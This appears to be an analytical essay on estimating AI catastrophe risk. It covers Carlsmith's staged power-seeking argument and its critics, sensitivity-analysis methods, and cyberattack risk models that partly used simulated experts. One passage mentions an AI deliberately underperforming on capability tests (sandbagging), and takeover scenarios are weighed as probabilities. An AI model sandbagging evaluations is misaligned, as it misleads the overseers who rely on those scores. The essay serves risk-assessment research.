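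Carlsmith discusses the same three worries and gives a different defence. Estimating the conclusion directly, or using very few steps, can hide how many things have to happen. Showing that one method has a bias doesn't show that another is better. Carlsmith did try a shorter version, with three steps:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
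| Safe versions are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity, catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

The shorter version gives nearly the same answer as the longer one, but this is weak evidence that the number of steps makes no difference, because Carlsmith deliberately made the figures consistent. He also doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, since the six-step version had become so familiar. Shortening the argument makes it only slightly less sensitive to small biases. Adding 0.3 to the log-odds of each of the three steps raises the overall estimate from 4.6 to 7.6 per cent, an increase of two-thirds, compared with four-fifths for the six-step version.

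The other column comes from Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Soares thought that even 77 per cent was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because some catastrophes would not fit all three steps. But the two columns differ by a factor of 17 on an identical list, so the number of steps can't explain the gap, and a small bias in each step wouldn't explain it either. More than half of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the last row. Soares expects that an AI system good enough at reasoning would find ways to overpower everyone at once, for instance with tiny self-copying machines, while Carlsmith gives much more weight to people noticing and responding.

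### Thirteen positive correlations

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that unnecessary stages matter less than people think, and that the main problem is failure to update. As an illustration, it calculates how the log-odds that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to each step correlate across reviewers. The six steps make 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations are positive. If each sign were a coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 per cent of the time.

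That test is not valid because the 15 coefficients come from only six columns of numbers, so they are not independent. If reviewers who rate step 1 highly also tend to rate steps 3 and 5 highly, then ratings for steps 3 and 5 will usually be positively correlated too. Many positive signs are therefore more likely than they would be with coin tosses. A fairer test would shuffle each step's answers among the reviewers thousands of times and count how often 13 positives appear. The post acknowledges this problem, as well as the possibility that its writer would have omitted the result had it gone the other way, and recommends putting almost no trust in it.

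The count also depends heavily on Soares, who answered three questions instead of six. The post spread each of his two answers of 95 per cent evenly over the steps that answer covered, which gave him very high values on five steps. Recalculating from the published answers reproduces the 13 positives, but without Soares only 10 of the 15 are positive. Fifteen coin tosses would give at least 10 heads about 15 per cent of the time. Leaving out the philosopher David Thorstad instead, whose overall estimate was 0.00002 per cent, raises the count to 14.

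Even a firm correlation would describe differences between people, none of whom need have made an error. If one reviewer is sure that every step has a 90 per cent chance and another is sure that every step has a 50 per cent chance, their answers correlate perfectly, yet each can multiply their own estimates correctly. The error appears only when someone who is unsure which reviewer is right averages their answers step by step and multiplies the averages.

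Some of the correlation may come from how people read the questions. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form sent to reviewers, asked for rough probabilities on claims it described as imprecise. A reviewer who takes phrases like "strong incentives" and "high-impact" in a weak sense will give higher figures for several steps without being any more worried.

Still, the combined estimate depends heavily on how the reviewers' answers correlate across steps. Averaging the answers for each step and then multiplying gives about 7.5 per cent (leaving out one anonymous reviewer who skipped a step). Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging gives about 16 per cent. Without Soares, the two figures are about 5.5 and 10 per cent. Someone who thinks each reviewer might be right about the whole subject should therefore not multiply the step averages.

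*Multiple stages of fallacy* draws a similar lesson for a single assessor. A trader who bets against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and loses each time should hesitate on Thursday, even if that day's bet concerns an unrelated company. Likewise, an assessor who imagines the first three steps coming true should place more trust in what the people who predicted them say about the fourth, even if their reasons are unclear. The post supports this with a theorem about an idealised reasoner. If a simple procedure produces a list of statements that all turn out to be true, the reasoner's confidence in the next one approaches certainty as the list grows without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much an assessor should raise the probability of the sixth step of six.

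### Comparing the product with a direct estimate

If multiplying makes people's answers too low, the product of a person's steps should be lower than the same person's direct estimate of the conclusion. Carlsmith's reviewers don't provide a good test of this, because nine of the twelve gave an overall figure equal or close to the product of their steps and so had presumably just multiplied. One exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. His steps multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall figure was 65 per cent.

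Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, seem at first to provide clearer evidence. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the argument, and Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their median estimates for the six steps were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times as high.

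The gap may reflect the fallacy, but medians can also produce a gap when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 90 and 30 per cent, 30 and 90 per cent, and 30 and 30 per cent. The median for each step is 30 per cent, and the product of the medians is 9 per cent. The forecasters' own products are 27, 27 and 9 per cent, with a median of 27 per cent. Good Judgment asked each forecaster whether the product of their steps differed from the probability they would have given directly, and the individual answers would be much better evidence than the two medians.

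The step estimates also show where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. They gave the first three steps together a probability of about 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's figure, and the last three together 0.5 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 25. A single overall estimate of 1 per cent would have hidden that they thought the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their total, partly because their written arguments weren't persuasive and partly because the last step is more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

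### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that staged estimates come out too high, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think they come out too low. Bates took the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's paper on the Fermi paradox, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted the survey questions from Carlsmith's steps, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

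Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates instead drew one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the draws, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. Bates's best estimate of the risk is the geometric mean of the results, 1.6 per cent.

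Bates explains the drop by pointing out that high draws can't make up for low ones. Four draws of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and a sixth draw of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. This is why the typical result is so low, but the mean is much higher. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which is 18.7 per cent here. Bates puts the simple average of the simulated results somewhat lower, at perhaps 15 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction to 1.6 per cent therefore comes from the choice of average rather than from the sampling.

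That choice led to a long argument among the essay's readers. Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. One reader objected with a case in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent. Over many such cases a person would win 25 per cent of the time, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent, and a person relying on that figure would turn the bet down.

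Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling forecasts, and that no single number should replace the whole distribution. Both points have some merit, but they don't justify the 1.6 per cent estimate. Pooling treats the survey answers as several people's attempts to judge the same thing, whereas the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world treats them as possible states of the world, one of which is real. Under the second interpretation, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean. One reader suggested pooling the opinions on each step with the geometric mean of odds, then using the ordinary mean for the remaining uncertainty.

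A more basic problem is that each simulated result mixes answers from different people. One run might combine a pessimist's view of how hard alignment is with an optimist's view of whether people could contain a hostile system, though perhaps nobody holds both views. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If people who are worried about one step tend to be worried about them all, drawing each answer independently breaks up their sets of high answers and makes the average too low. There is a hint of this bias in the survey. When Bates asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2 per cent. Among the experts it was 39.1 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent from multiplying their average answers for each step. The multiple-stage fallacy could also explain those gaps, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the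 averages alone.

These objections weaken Bates's headline figure more than the advice on where to do research. In the simulations, whether a misaligned AGI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity was the step that best separated high-risk results from low-risk ones. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step, which Carlsmith put at 40 per cent and the superforecasters at 5 per cent.

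### Fifty small routes

When someone lists routes to disaster instead of steps, reluctance to give extreme probabilities raises the overall estimate instead of lowering it. Suppose an assessor lists fifty independent routes and rates each at 1 per cent because they are unwilling to go lower. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If each route should have been rated at 0.1 per cent, the right answer is about 5 per cent. Adding more unlikely routes in this way can make almost any disaster look probable.

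People rarely write such a calculation down. More often they say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and leave the reader to guess the total. The error is then harder to catch than Silver's because there are no figures to check.

Whether a bias raises or lowers the final risk can depend on which outcome the assessor breaks down. An assessor who gives every step 80 per cent will estimate a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe after listing six steps towards it, but a 74 per cent chance after listing six steps towards safety. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's framing may have lowered estimates in this way. Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, while Lifland would rather ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland's own answers to the six questions multiply to 30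 per cent, so an assessor who is worried enough can still reach a high estimate under Carlsmith's framing. Assessors can guard against the effect by estimating the risk both ways and investigating any difference.

The dispute was still going on a decade after Yudkowsky's post. An optimist who broke the case for AI doom into five stages got the familiar reply that even a 90 per cent probability for every stage gives only 59 per cent overall. Critics have also made the same charge against pessimists. In one pessimistic argument, perhaps two dozen things will change between the period when people can still correct AI systems and the period when a mistake is fatal, and developers won't get all of them right on the first try. If developers have an independent 95 per cent chance of handling each change, they have only a 29 per cent chance of handling all 24. For a 90 per cent chance overall, they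 would need 99.6 per cent on each.

The critics compare this with image generators, which had to learn hands, birds, composition and colour. The same training improved all of these abilities together, so anyone who multiplied separate chances of success for each would have wrongly concluded that image generators were impossible. The comparison shows that successes can be strongly correlated. It is weaker evidence that developers would succeed on a first attempt, because the early image generators were bad and their makers could keep trying.

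Some people think Carlsmith's 80 per cent for strong incentives is too low now that companies are spending so heavily on AI agents. Defenders of a figure around 90 per cent reply that the step concerns a narrowly defined kind of system, and that some other design might be more useful. The disagreement has little effect on the total, which rises only from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent even if the step is raised to 100 per cent. If the first two steps both come true, the remaining four multiply to 9.9 per cent on Carlsmith's original figures. The people who gave those figures could then estimate the last four steps again. A large rise would suggest that they had not fully imagined the first two coming true, though some of it might be due to other things they had learned in the meantime.

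## Sensitivity analysis and what it misses

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and records how far the result moves. In the two-route example, raising any one of the five component estimates by 20 per cent leaves the total at 0.008 or less, under the tolerance of 0.01, but raising all five by that much takes it to about 0.0107. A reader who saw only that no single input moves the result much might wrongly conclude that small errors don't matter. Engineers and statisticians have several tools for sensitivity analysis, but most of these tools would not reveal the problem unless the assessor looked for it.

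### Importance measures

Reliability engineers rank the events in a fault tree by importance. Let R be the aggregate estimate, R(1) its value if a given event is certain to happen, and R(0) its value if the event can't happen. The three most common measures are

Birnbaum importance = R(1) − R(0)

Fussell-Vesely importance = P(at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs) ÷ R

risk achievement worth = R(1) ÷ R

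| Component event | Estimate | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals fail | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Account screening fails | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| A thief steals the weights | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 36 |
| The thief causes serious harm | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 3.1 |

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the total changes as an event's probability changes. It depends on the estimates for the other events, but not on the event's own. For refusals it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the chance that an attacker who gets past them also gets past screening and succeeds. If both of those estimates are half what they should be, the correct importance is 0.08. Rausand's *Component Importance* suggests starting a study with rough estimates, then spending most of the time getting good data for the events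 that score highest. That is sensible, but an event can be overlooked because the rough estimates for the other events were too low.

An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves that event. For rare events it equals the event's elasticity, so the five values add up to about 2.29, the elasticity to a shared bias found earlier. An assessor whose software lists these values can therefore estimate the effect of a small shared bias by adding them. The software may also report a single Fussell-Vesely value for a group of events, which is the share of the risk that involves at least one of them. Borgonovo notes that for events under the same AND gate, this group value is no larger than the value for one event alone. For all five events in the example, the group value is 1, less than half the elasticity.

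Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would grow if an event were certain. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined it in work for the NRC, along with risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the event could not happen. They recommend risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk achievement worth is more useful for finding dangerous errors, because it is an upper limit on the factor by which the total could rise if one underestimated probability were corrected. Suppose the developer adds a single event that would cause serious misuse by itself, and puts its probability at 0.00001. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.0014, so a 20 per cent error in its probability would barely change the total. But its risk achievement worth is about 143, and if the right probability were 0.004, the total would be above the tolerance.

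When events depend on one another, "certain to happen" can mean that someone makes an event happen or that we learn it has happened. In the earlier example, two safeguards each fail against 10 per cent of attackers, and both fail against 3.25 per cent because attackers vary in skill. If the developer switches one off, 10 per cent of attackers get through, about 3 times as many. If the developer learns that one has just failed against a particular attacker, the chance of that attacker getting past both is 32.5 per cent, 10 times the original figure. Borgonovo points out that standard software sets the event's probability to 1 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, which is appropriate only when someone has switched the safeguard off.

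Borgonovo also shows that ranking by Birnbaum importance means assuming that every probability could be wrong by the same absolute amount, while ranking by Fussell-Vesely importance means assuming that every probability could be wrong by the same percentage. An absolute error of 0.01 is half of the theft estimate but a twentieth of the estimated probability that an attempt succeeds. In AI assessments, where estimates range from near-certainties to tiny fractions, it is usually easier to defend assuming equal percentage errors or equal shifts in log-odds.

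### One estimate at a time

In the most familiar sensitivity test, analysts move each input from a low value to a high one while holding the others at their central values. They often plot the results as horizontal bars with the widest at the top, which gives the "tornado" chart its name. The table shows the two-route example with increases of 20 per cent.

| Estimates raised by 20 per cent | Total |
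|---|---|
| None | 0.0070 |
| Any one on route 1 | 0.0074 |
| Either one on route 2 | 0.0080 |
| All three on route 1 | 0.0085 |
| Both on route 2 | 0.0092 |
| All five | 0.0107 |

The five separate increases add up to 0.0032, which would already take the total to 0.0102. Only the remaining 0.0005 comes from the increases multiplying one another. A reader of the tornado chart could therefore have caught this failure by adding the bars.

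In Carlsmith's six-step estimate, adding 0.3 to the log-odds of any single step raises the overall probability from 5.1 per cent to at most 6.1 per cent, whereas adding 0.3 to all six raises it to 9.3 per cent.

Nuclear regulators use a much stricter version of the test. In the NRC's guidance, an analyst divides the highest acceptable risk by the present estimate to get a maximum acceptable risk achievement worth. For a plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year and a limit of 5 in 100,000, the maximum is 1.7. If an event's risk achievement worth is below that, no error in its probability can push the plant over the limit, so the analyst doesn't need to examine that event individually. In the two-route example, the maximum is 0.01 ÷ 0.007, or 1.43. All five events exceed it, so each one needs a closer look.

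Even this test can miss a shared error. Suppose misuse by a third route requires only that two monitors fail, and each has an estimated failure probability of 0.001. The route adds one in a million to the total. If one monitor is certain to fail, the total rises only to 0.008, a risk achievement worth of 1.14, so each monitor passes the test. If both are certain to fail, misuse is certain. The NRC therefore warns that analysts can't calculate a group's importance by adding up the individual values. When several estimates share an uncertain assumption, it tells analysts to set all those probabilities to 1 together and rerun the whole model.

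### Shares of variance

Other methods vary all the inputs at once. The assessor gives each input a probability distribution, and the method divides the variance of the result among the inputs. The best-known measures are the Sobol indices. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one of the inputs,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | every input except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that the assessor could expect to remove by learning only the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the assessor learned the true value of every other input. When the inputs are independent, the gap between the two indices comes from interactions, such as those between estimates multiplied together on the same route.

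Suppose every input in the two-route example is independent and has a standard deviation equal to half its mean. The left-hand pair of columns gives the indices for this case. The right-hand pair gives them after the developer has become much more confident about theft and reduced its standard deviation to 5 per cent of the mean.

| Input | First-order | Total | First-order, confident about theft | Total, confident about theft |
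|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input on route 1 | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% |
| Theft | 35.0% | 43.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Harm after a theft | 35.0% | 43.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |

Theft has gone from joint most important input to least important, although only the developer's confidence has changed. If that confidence is misplaced and the right probability is 0.04 instead of 0.02, the total is 0.012 and the model should fail. A reviewer who checked the inputs in order of their Sobol indices, highest first, would check the theft estimate last.

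This is the main limit of variance-based methods for finding bias. They divide up the assessor's stated uncertainty, so an estimate that is wrong but has a narrow range looks unimportant, and one entered as a single fixed number has an index of exactly zero. People's ranges tend to be too narrow, so this matters in practice. Fussell-Vesely importance ignores the stated range, so it stays at 0.71 for theft in both cases. An input with a high Fussell-Vesely importance and a tiny Sobol index therefore deserves suspicion, because the result depends heavily on it and the assessor has claimed to know it well.

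A shared bias barely affects the indices either. If the mean of every input rises by 20 per cent and the relative spreads stay at one half, theft's first-order index falls from 35 to 32 per cent, but the total crosses the tolerance.

Variance is also an incomplete description of uncertainty. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead:

delta = ½ × E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the result before learning Xᵢ, and f(y | Xᵢ) is the distribution afterwards. Delta is 0 if learning the input would leave the distribution unchanged and approaches 1 if it would change the distribution almost completely. Suppose attackers might make either a steady $5 million a year or an all-or-nothing attempt that brings in $0 or $10 million with equal probability, and the assessor thinks the two strategies equally likely. The average loss is the same for both, so the first-order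 Sobol index for the choice of strategy is zero. Its delta (with sums in place of the integral) is 0.5, because learning the strategy would greatly change the assessor's estimate of the chance of a $10 million loss. But delta also depends on the stated distributions, so an assessor who was wrongly certain that attackers prefer steady income would get a delta of zero.

### When the inputs are correlated

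Sobol indices are easy to interpret only when the inputs are independent. Suppose a result is the sum of two equally uncertain, normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.8. Learning either input also reveals a lot about the other, so each has a first-order index of 0.9, and the two indices add up to 1.8. The total index of each is only 0.1, because once one input is known, there is little left to learn from the other. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that analysts can't read these indices as percentages of the variance when inputs are dependent.

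*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares two ways to deal with this. One is to report an input's importance both with and without the part it shares with other inputs, which here gives 0.9 and 0.1. The other is to calculate Shapley effects, which apply a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, records how much more variance each explains, and averages over every possible order. In the example, whichever input comes first explains 90 per cent of the variance and the other explains the remaining 10, so each averages 50 per cent.

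Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, when the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect equals its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is involved in. In the two-route example with equal relative spreads, the Shapley effect is 39 per cent for each input on route 2 and 7 per cent for each input on route 1.

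These percentages can also mislead. Suppose the result depends only on input A, and input B is not used in the calculation but has a correlation of 0.8 with A. On the same assumptions, B still gets a Shapley effect of 32 per cent, although changing B would not change the result. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* also warns that the method can't distinguish the effects of interaction from those of dependence. Dependence makes the calculation harder too. The quick way to estimate Shapley effects takes some inputs from one random sample and the rest from another. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) notes that this fails for dependent inputs, because it produces combinations in the wrong proportions. The program must instead draw each missing input from its distribution given the others, which an assessor working from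 expert judgement may not know.

When the correlation has a known cause, a simpler remedy is to make that cause an input. If two monitors share one uncertain miss rate q, both miss an attack with probability q², and a 1 per cent rise in q raises that probability by about 2 per cent. A test that changes one monitor's miss rate at a time would show a rise of 1 per cent for each. Rausand notes that analysts can use the same derivative for a shared failure rate as for any other parameter.

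The same approach works for a shared misjudgement. Suppose the developer multiplies all five inputs in the two-route example by a common factor, to allow for the chance that everyone has misjudged attackers. The factor has a median of 1 and a spread of about 20 per cent, while each input keeps its own independent spread of 50 per cent. The common factor accounts for about 35 per cent of the variance in the total, twice as much as the theft estimate does. A variance-based method can therefore show that a small shared error matters more than a large individual one, but only after someone has recognised that the shared error is possible and estimated its size.

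### Testing groups of estimates together

A joint-bias test does not require a full set of probability distributions. The assessor moves related estimates together and sees what happens:

1. Write down what each component estimate rests on, such as a dataset, a team, a language model, a test method or an assumption about attackers. Put estimates with a common source in the same group. An estimate can belong to several groups.
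2. Work out which way an error in the source would push each estimate. A team that underrates attackers will set the chance that a safeguard fails too low and the chance that guards catch an intruder too high, so those two estimates need shifts in opposite directions.
3. Choose a scale. A shift in log-odds works for probabilities of any size, and a percentage works for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage in dollars.
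4. Choose the size of the shift and give a reason for it.
5. Shift every estimate in one group, leave the rest alone, and run the whole model again. Then do the same in the opposite direction.
6. Repeat this for each group, for pairs of groups and for all the groups at once, and record every result next to the tolerance.

One test of this kind raised Carlsmith's estimates for steps 3, 4 and 5 together, because all three depend on how people respond to warning signs.

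Choosing the groups takes the most judgement. The NRC's draft guidance groups events whose probabilities analysts estimated from the same data, and warns against confusing these groups with common-cause groups. All the pumps in one cooling system might form a common-cause group, while the shared-data group might include every pump of that type in the plant. EPRI also groups estimates that rest on the same assumption or depend on the same working conditions. The NRC's final guidance gives the example of a plant that has lost its power supply. The batteries last longer if staff switch off inessential equipment, and staff need the batteries to restart some of the diesel generators. An analyst should test the uncertainties about the batteries and the staff together, because their combined effect may be greater than the sum of their separate effects.

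Analysts also need to justify the size of the shift. According to the NRC, they commonly multiply values by 2, 5 or 10, but the result means little unless they can explain the factor from what they know about the source of the uncertainty. An NRC advisory committee found weak justification for the factor of five applied to failure rates in a draft industry guide, and asked for a better one. In AI assessments, one defensible basis for the factor is the typical gap between two independent teams' estimates of the same quantity.

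EPRI recommends four grouped tests for any nuclear plant and shows the results for a boiling-water reactor with an estimated core damage frequency of 3.7 per million years.

| Estimates changed together | All at their 5th percentile | All at their 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Human error probabilities | 0.29 times the original | 5.7 times the original |
| Common-cause failure probabilities | 0.72 times the original | 1.7 times the original |

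Even with every human error probability at its 95th percentile, the frequency is 21 per million years, well under the limit of 100 that EPRI used for comparison. This is strong evidence that a bias in those estimates alone would not change the verdict. The result isn't a complete bound, because a different model of human error might give values above the 95th percentile, as EPRI acknowledges. EPRI also reused the existing list of cut sets, so the calculation omitted any that the software had already discarded as too rare.

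EPRI expects some of the effects to cancel when analysts combine several uncertainties, because it believes that "there is no significant bias in the model". That belief is reasonable for a mature plant model that many reviewers have checked against decades of operating data. An AI assessor has no comparable grounds for it. A joint-bias test is meant to show what happens if the belief is wrong.

In the two-route example, suppose the developer took the failure rates for refusals and screening from one set of simulated attacks, and the two estimates of whether attackers succeed from a panel of experts. The theft estimate came from a security audit. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives these totals:

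| Estimates shifted | Total |
|---|---|
| Simulated attacks (refusals, screening) | 0.0091 |
| Expert panel (success of the attempt, harm after a theft) | 0.0094 |
| Security audit (theft) | 0.0094 |
| Simulated attacks and expert panel | 0.0122 |
| Simulated attacks and security audit | 0.0115 |
| Expert panel and security audit | 0.0126 |
| All three | 0.0155 |

The assessment still passes when any one group of estimates is varied alone, but it fails when any two are varied together. The verdict therefore depends on whether the three sources could be wrong for the same reason. If the people who designed the simulated attacks, the experts and the auditors all based their assumptions about attackers on the same few past incidents, the five estimates belong in one group, and the developer should use the last row.

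## Fault-tree and Bayesian-network models of AI risk

Murray and colleagues published nine cyberattack models in December 2025, each of which estimates the yearly damage in dollars from one type of attack, ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. Both human experts and simulated experts supplied estimates for one model, so we can see how much small differences between the two sets of estimates grew in the total.

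### Four numbers multiplied together

That model concerns ransomware attacks on small firms. Before AI enters the picture, its best guesses give

10 groups × 200 attempts per group a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million damage per success ≈ $102 million a year

If all four numbers should have been 20 per cent higher, the right answer would be about $212 million.

The 0.064 chance of success is itself the product of the chances for nine steps that can fail, which average about 0.74. Raising each step's chance to 0.78 would raise the attack's chance to 0.107. The damage is a sum of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom (an average that includes victims who refuse to pay). A 50 per cent error in the ransom changes the total by only 10 per cent, while the same error in the number of groups changes it by 50 per cent.

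Murray and colleagues compared part of this product with outside data. Their figures imply that the ten groups collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to the 3,000 or so people they believe do this work gives about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. A comparison like this can expose a bias that has built up over many steps, which a reviewer checking one step at a time would probably miss. But the headcount is rough, and the comparison leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80 per cent of the damage. There is also no such total to compare with the figures for attackers who use AI.

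### Earlier steps and benchmark scores

Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. They argue that experts need not consider earlier steps, because an attack ends if any step fails. This is correct if the expert takes "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every step before it succeeded too. An expert who considers only the previous step's success will give too low an estimate.

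In the earlier mix of weak and strong attackers, nine in ten attackers beat any one safeguard 5 per cent of the time, and the rest beat it 55 per cent of the time. The chance that an attacker beats three such safeguards is 0.017. An expert who considers only one previous success would put the chance of beating the second safeguard at 0.325, use the same figure for the third, and get 0.011 for all three, which is more than a third too low. Assuming independence gives 0.001, which is much less accurate.

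The estimates also depend on how capable the attackers' AI is. Murray and colleagues measured this with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated the chance that a given step would succeed if an AI could solve every task up to a certain one. The benchmark scores are at the top of the resulting Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. A higher score can therefore raise many factors at once. This is realistic because a capable AI will help with several parts of an attack.

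An error in the scores can also affect many factors at once. An AI may do worse on a test than it could, either because the testers made too little effort or because the AI held back on purpose. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause of underestimation" and expect it to outweigh every other parameter in a model that includes it, but the nine models leave it out. If better testing raised the estimates for five of the steps, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage by 10 per cent each, the estimated total would more than double.

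### Sampling one expert at a time

To calculate the total and its uncertainty, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues chose this method because an expert's estimates for different factors tend to be correlated. Somebody who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to make each attack more damaging.

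Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. If a simulation uses one expert's answers for all four factors in each run, half the runs give a sixteenfold increase and half give none, for an average multiplier of 8.5. If it instead chooses an expert separately for each factor, the average is only 5.1, and seven runs in eight combine the two experts' answers in a way that neither believes. Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument had this flaw of mixing different experts' answers within a run.

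The method also helps with a problem caused by dividing an attack into fine steps. Experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, and a mixture of their answers may describe one that couldn't happen. Taking all the answers from one person keeps them closer to a single scenario.

The program doesn't account for uncertainty shared across a single expert's answers, because it still draws that expert's factors separately once it has fixed the benchmark scores. If an expert thinks AI is equally likely to triple all four factors or leave them all unchanged, the average increase should be 41-fold, but separate draws give 16-fold. If all the experts are biased in the same direction, every run will be too.

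Every expert counts equally, so one person's mistake has a limited effect. One of the human experts gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they ignored the baseline. If the nine experts agreed on everything else, this would lower the average total by about 7 per cent.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The ransomware model had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each person made 50 estimates per round, each with a range and reasons. Doing this for nine models would have taken too long, so the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the AI figures for the other eight by answering in turn as five different simulated specialists. How well the simulated experts match the human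 ones on the ransomware model therefore matters for the other eight models.

The human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimates produced increases in total risk that were in some cases more than ten times as large.

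The table shows how gaps of these sizes build up if they all go in the same direction.

| Simulated estimates, compared with human ones | Human total ÷ simulated total |
|---|---|
| Six probabilities, each 6% lower | 1.4 |
| Six probabilities, each 15% lower | 2.7 |
| One quantity 70% lower | 3.3 |
| Two quantities, each 70% lower | 11 |
| Two quantities 70% lower and six probabilities 6% lower | 16 |

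The probabilities alone can't explain a tenfold gap, even if all six differed by the largest amount, but two multiplied quantities can. The real differences in probability probably cancelled in part, since 6 per cent is their average size and some may have been in the opposite direction.

The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive because probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent. A step that already succeeds 74 per cent of the time can become at most about 36 per cent likelier to succeed, however capable the AI, so two estimators with very different views of AI may give similar answers. The number of attackers has no such limit. The human experts, too, disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, increasingly so as the benchmark tasks got harder.

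Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts disagreed less with one another, perhaps because the five descriptions were too alike. They also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, although by definition it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts avoided this, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers.

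The experts' ranges were not always a good guide either. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should be less sure and so give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

Two checks in the methodology paper look reassuring for single estimates but are less informative about a product of several. In the first, the simulated experts' answers based on the two benchmarks stayed within about 6 per cent of each other. If six answers all differed by that much in the same direction, their products would differ by about 40 per cent. In the second, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a human reviewer, who objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer would catch an odd-looking number, but not that anyone would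 notice if all twelve were 10 per cent too low, which would make their product 72 per cent too low.

### Small changes in several factors

The model of ransomware attacks on large firms, like the espionage model described earlier, gave a lower risk with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute both results partly to small decreases in several factors, which together had a large effect. In the espionage model, all four main factors fell. If four factors each fall by 15 per cent, their product falls by almost half.

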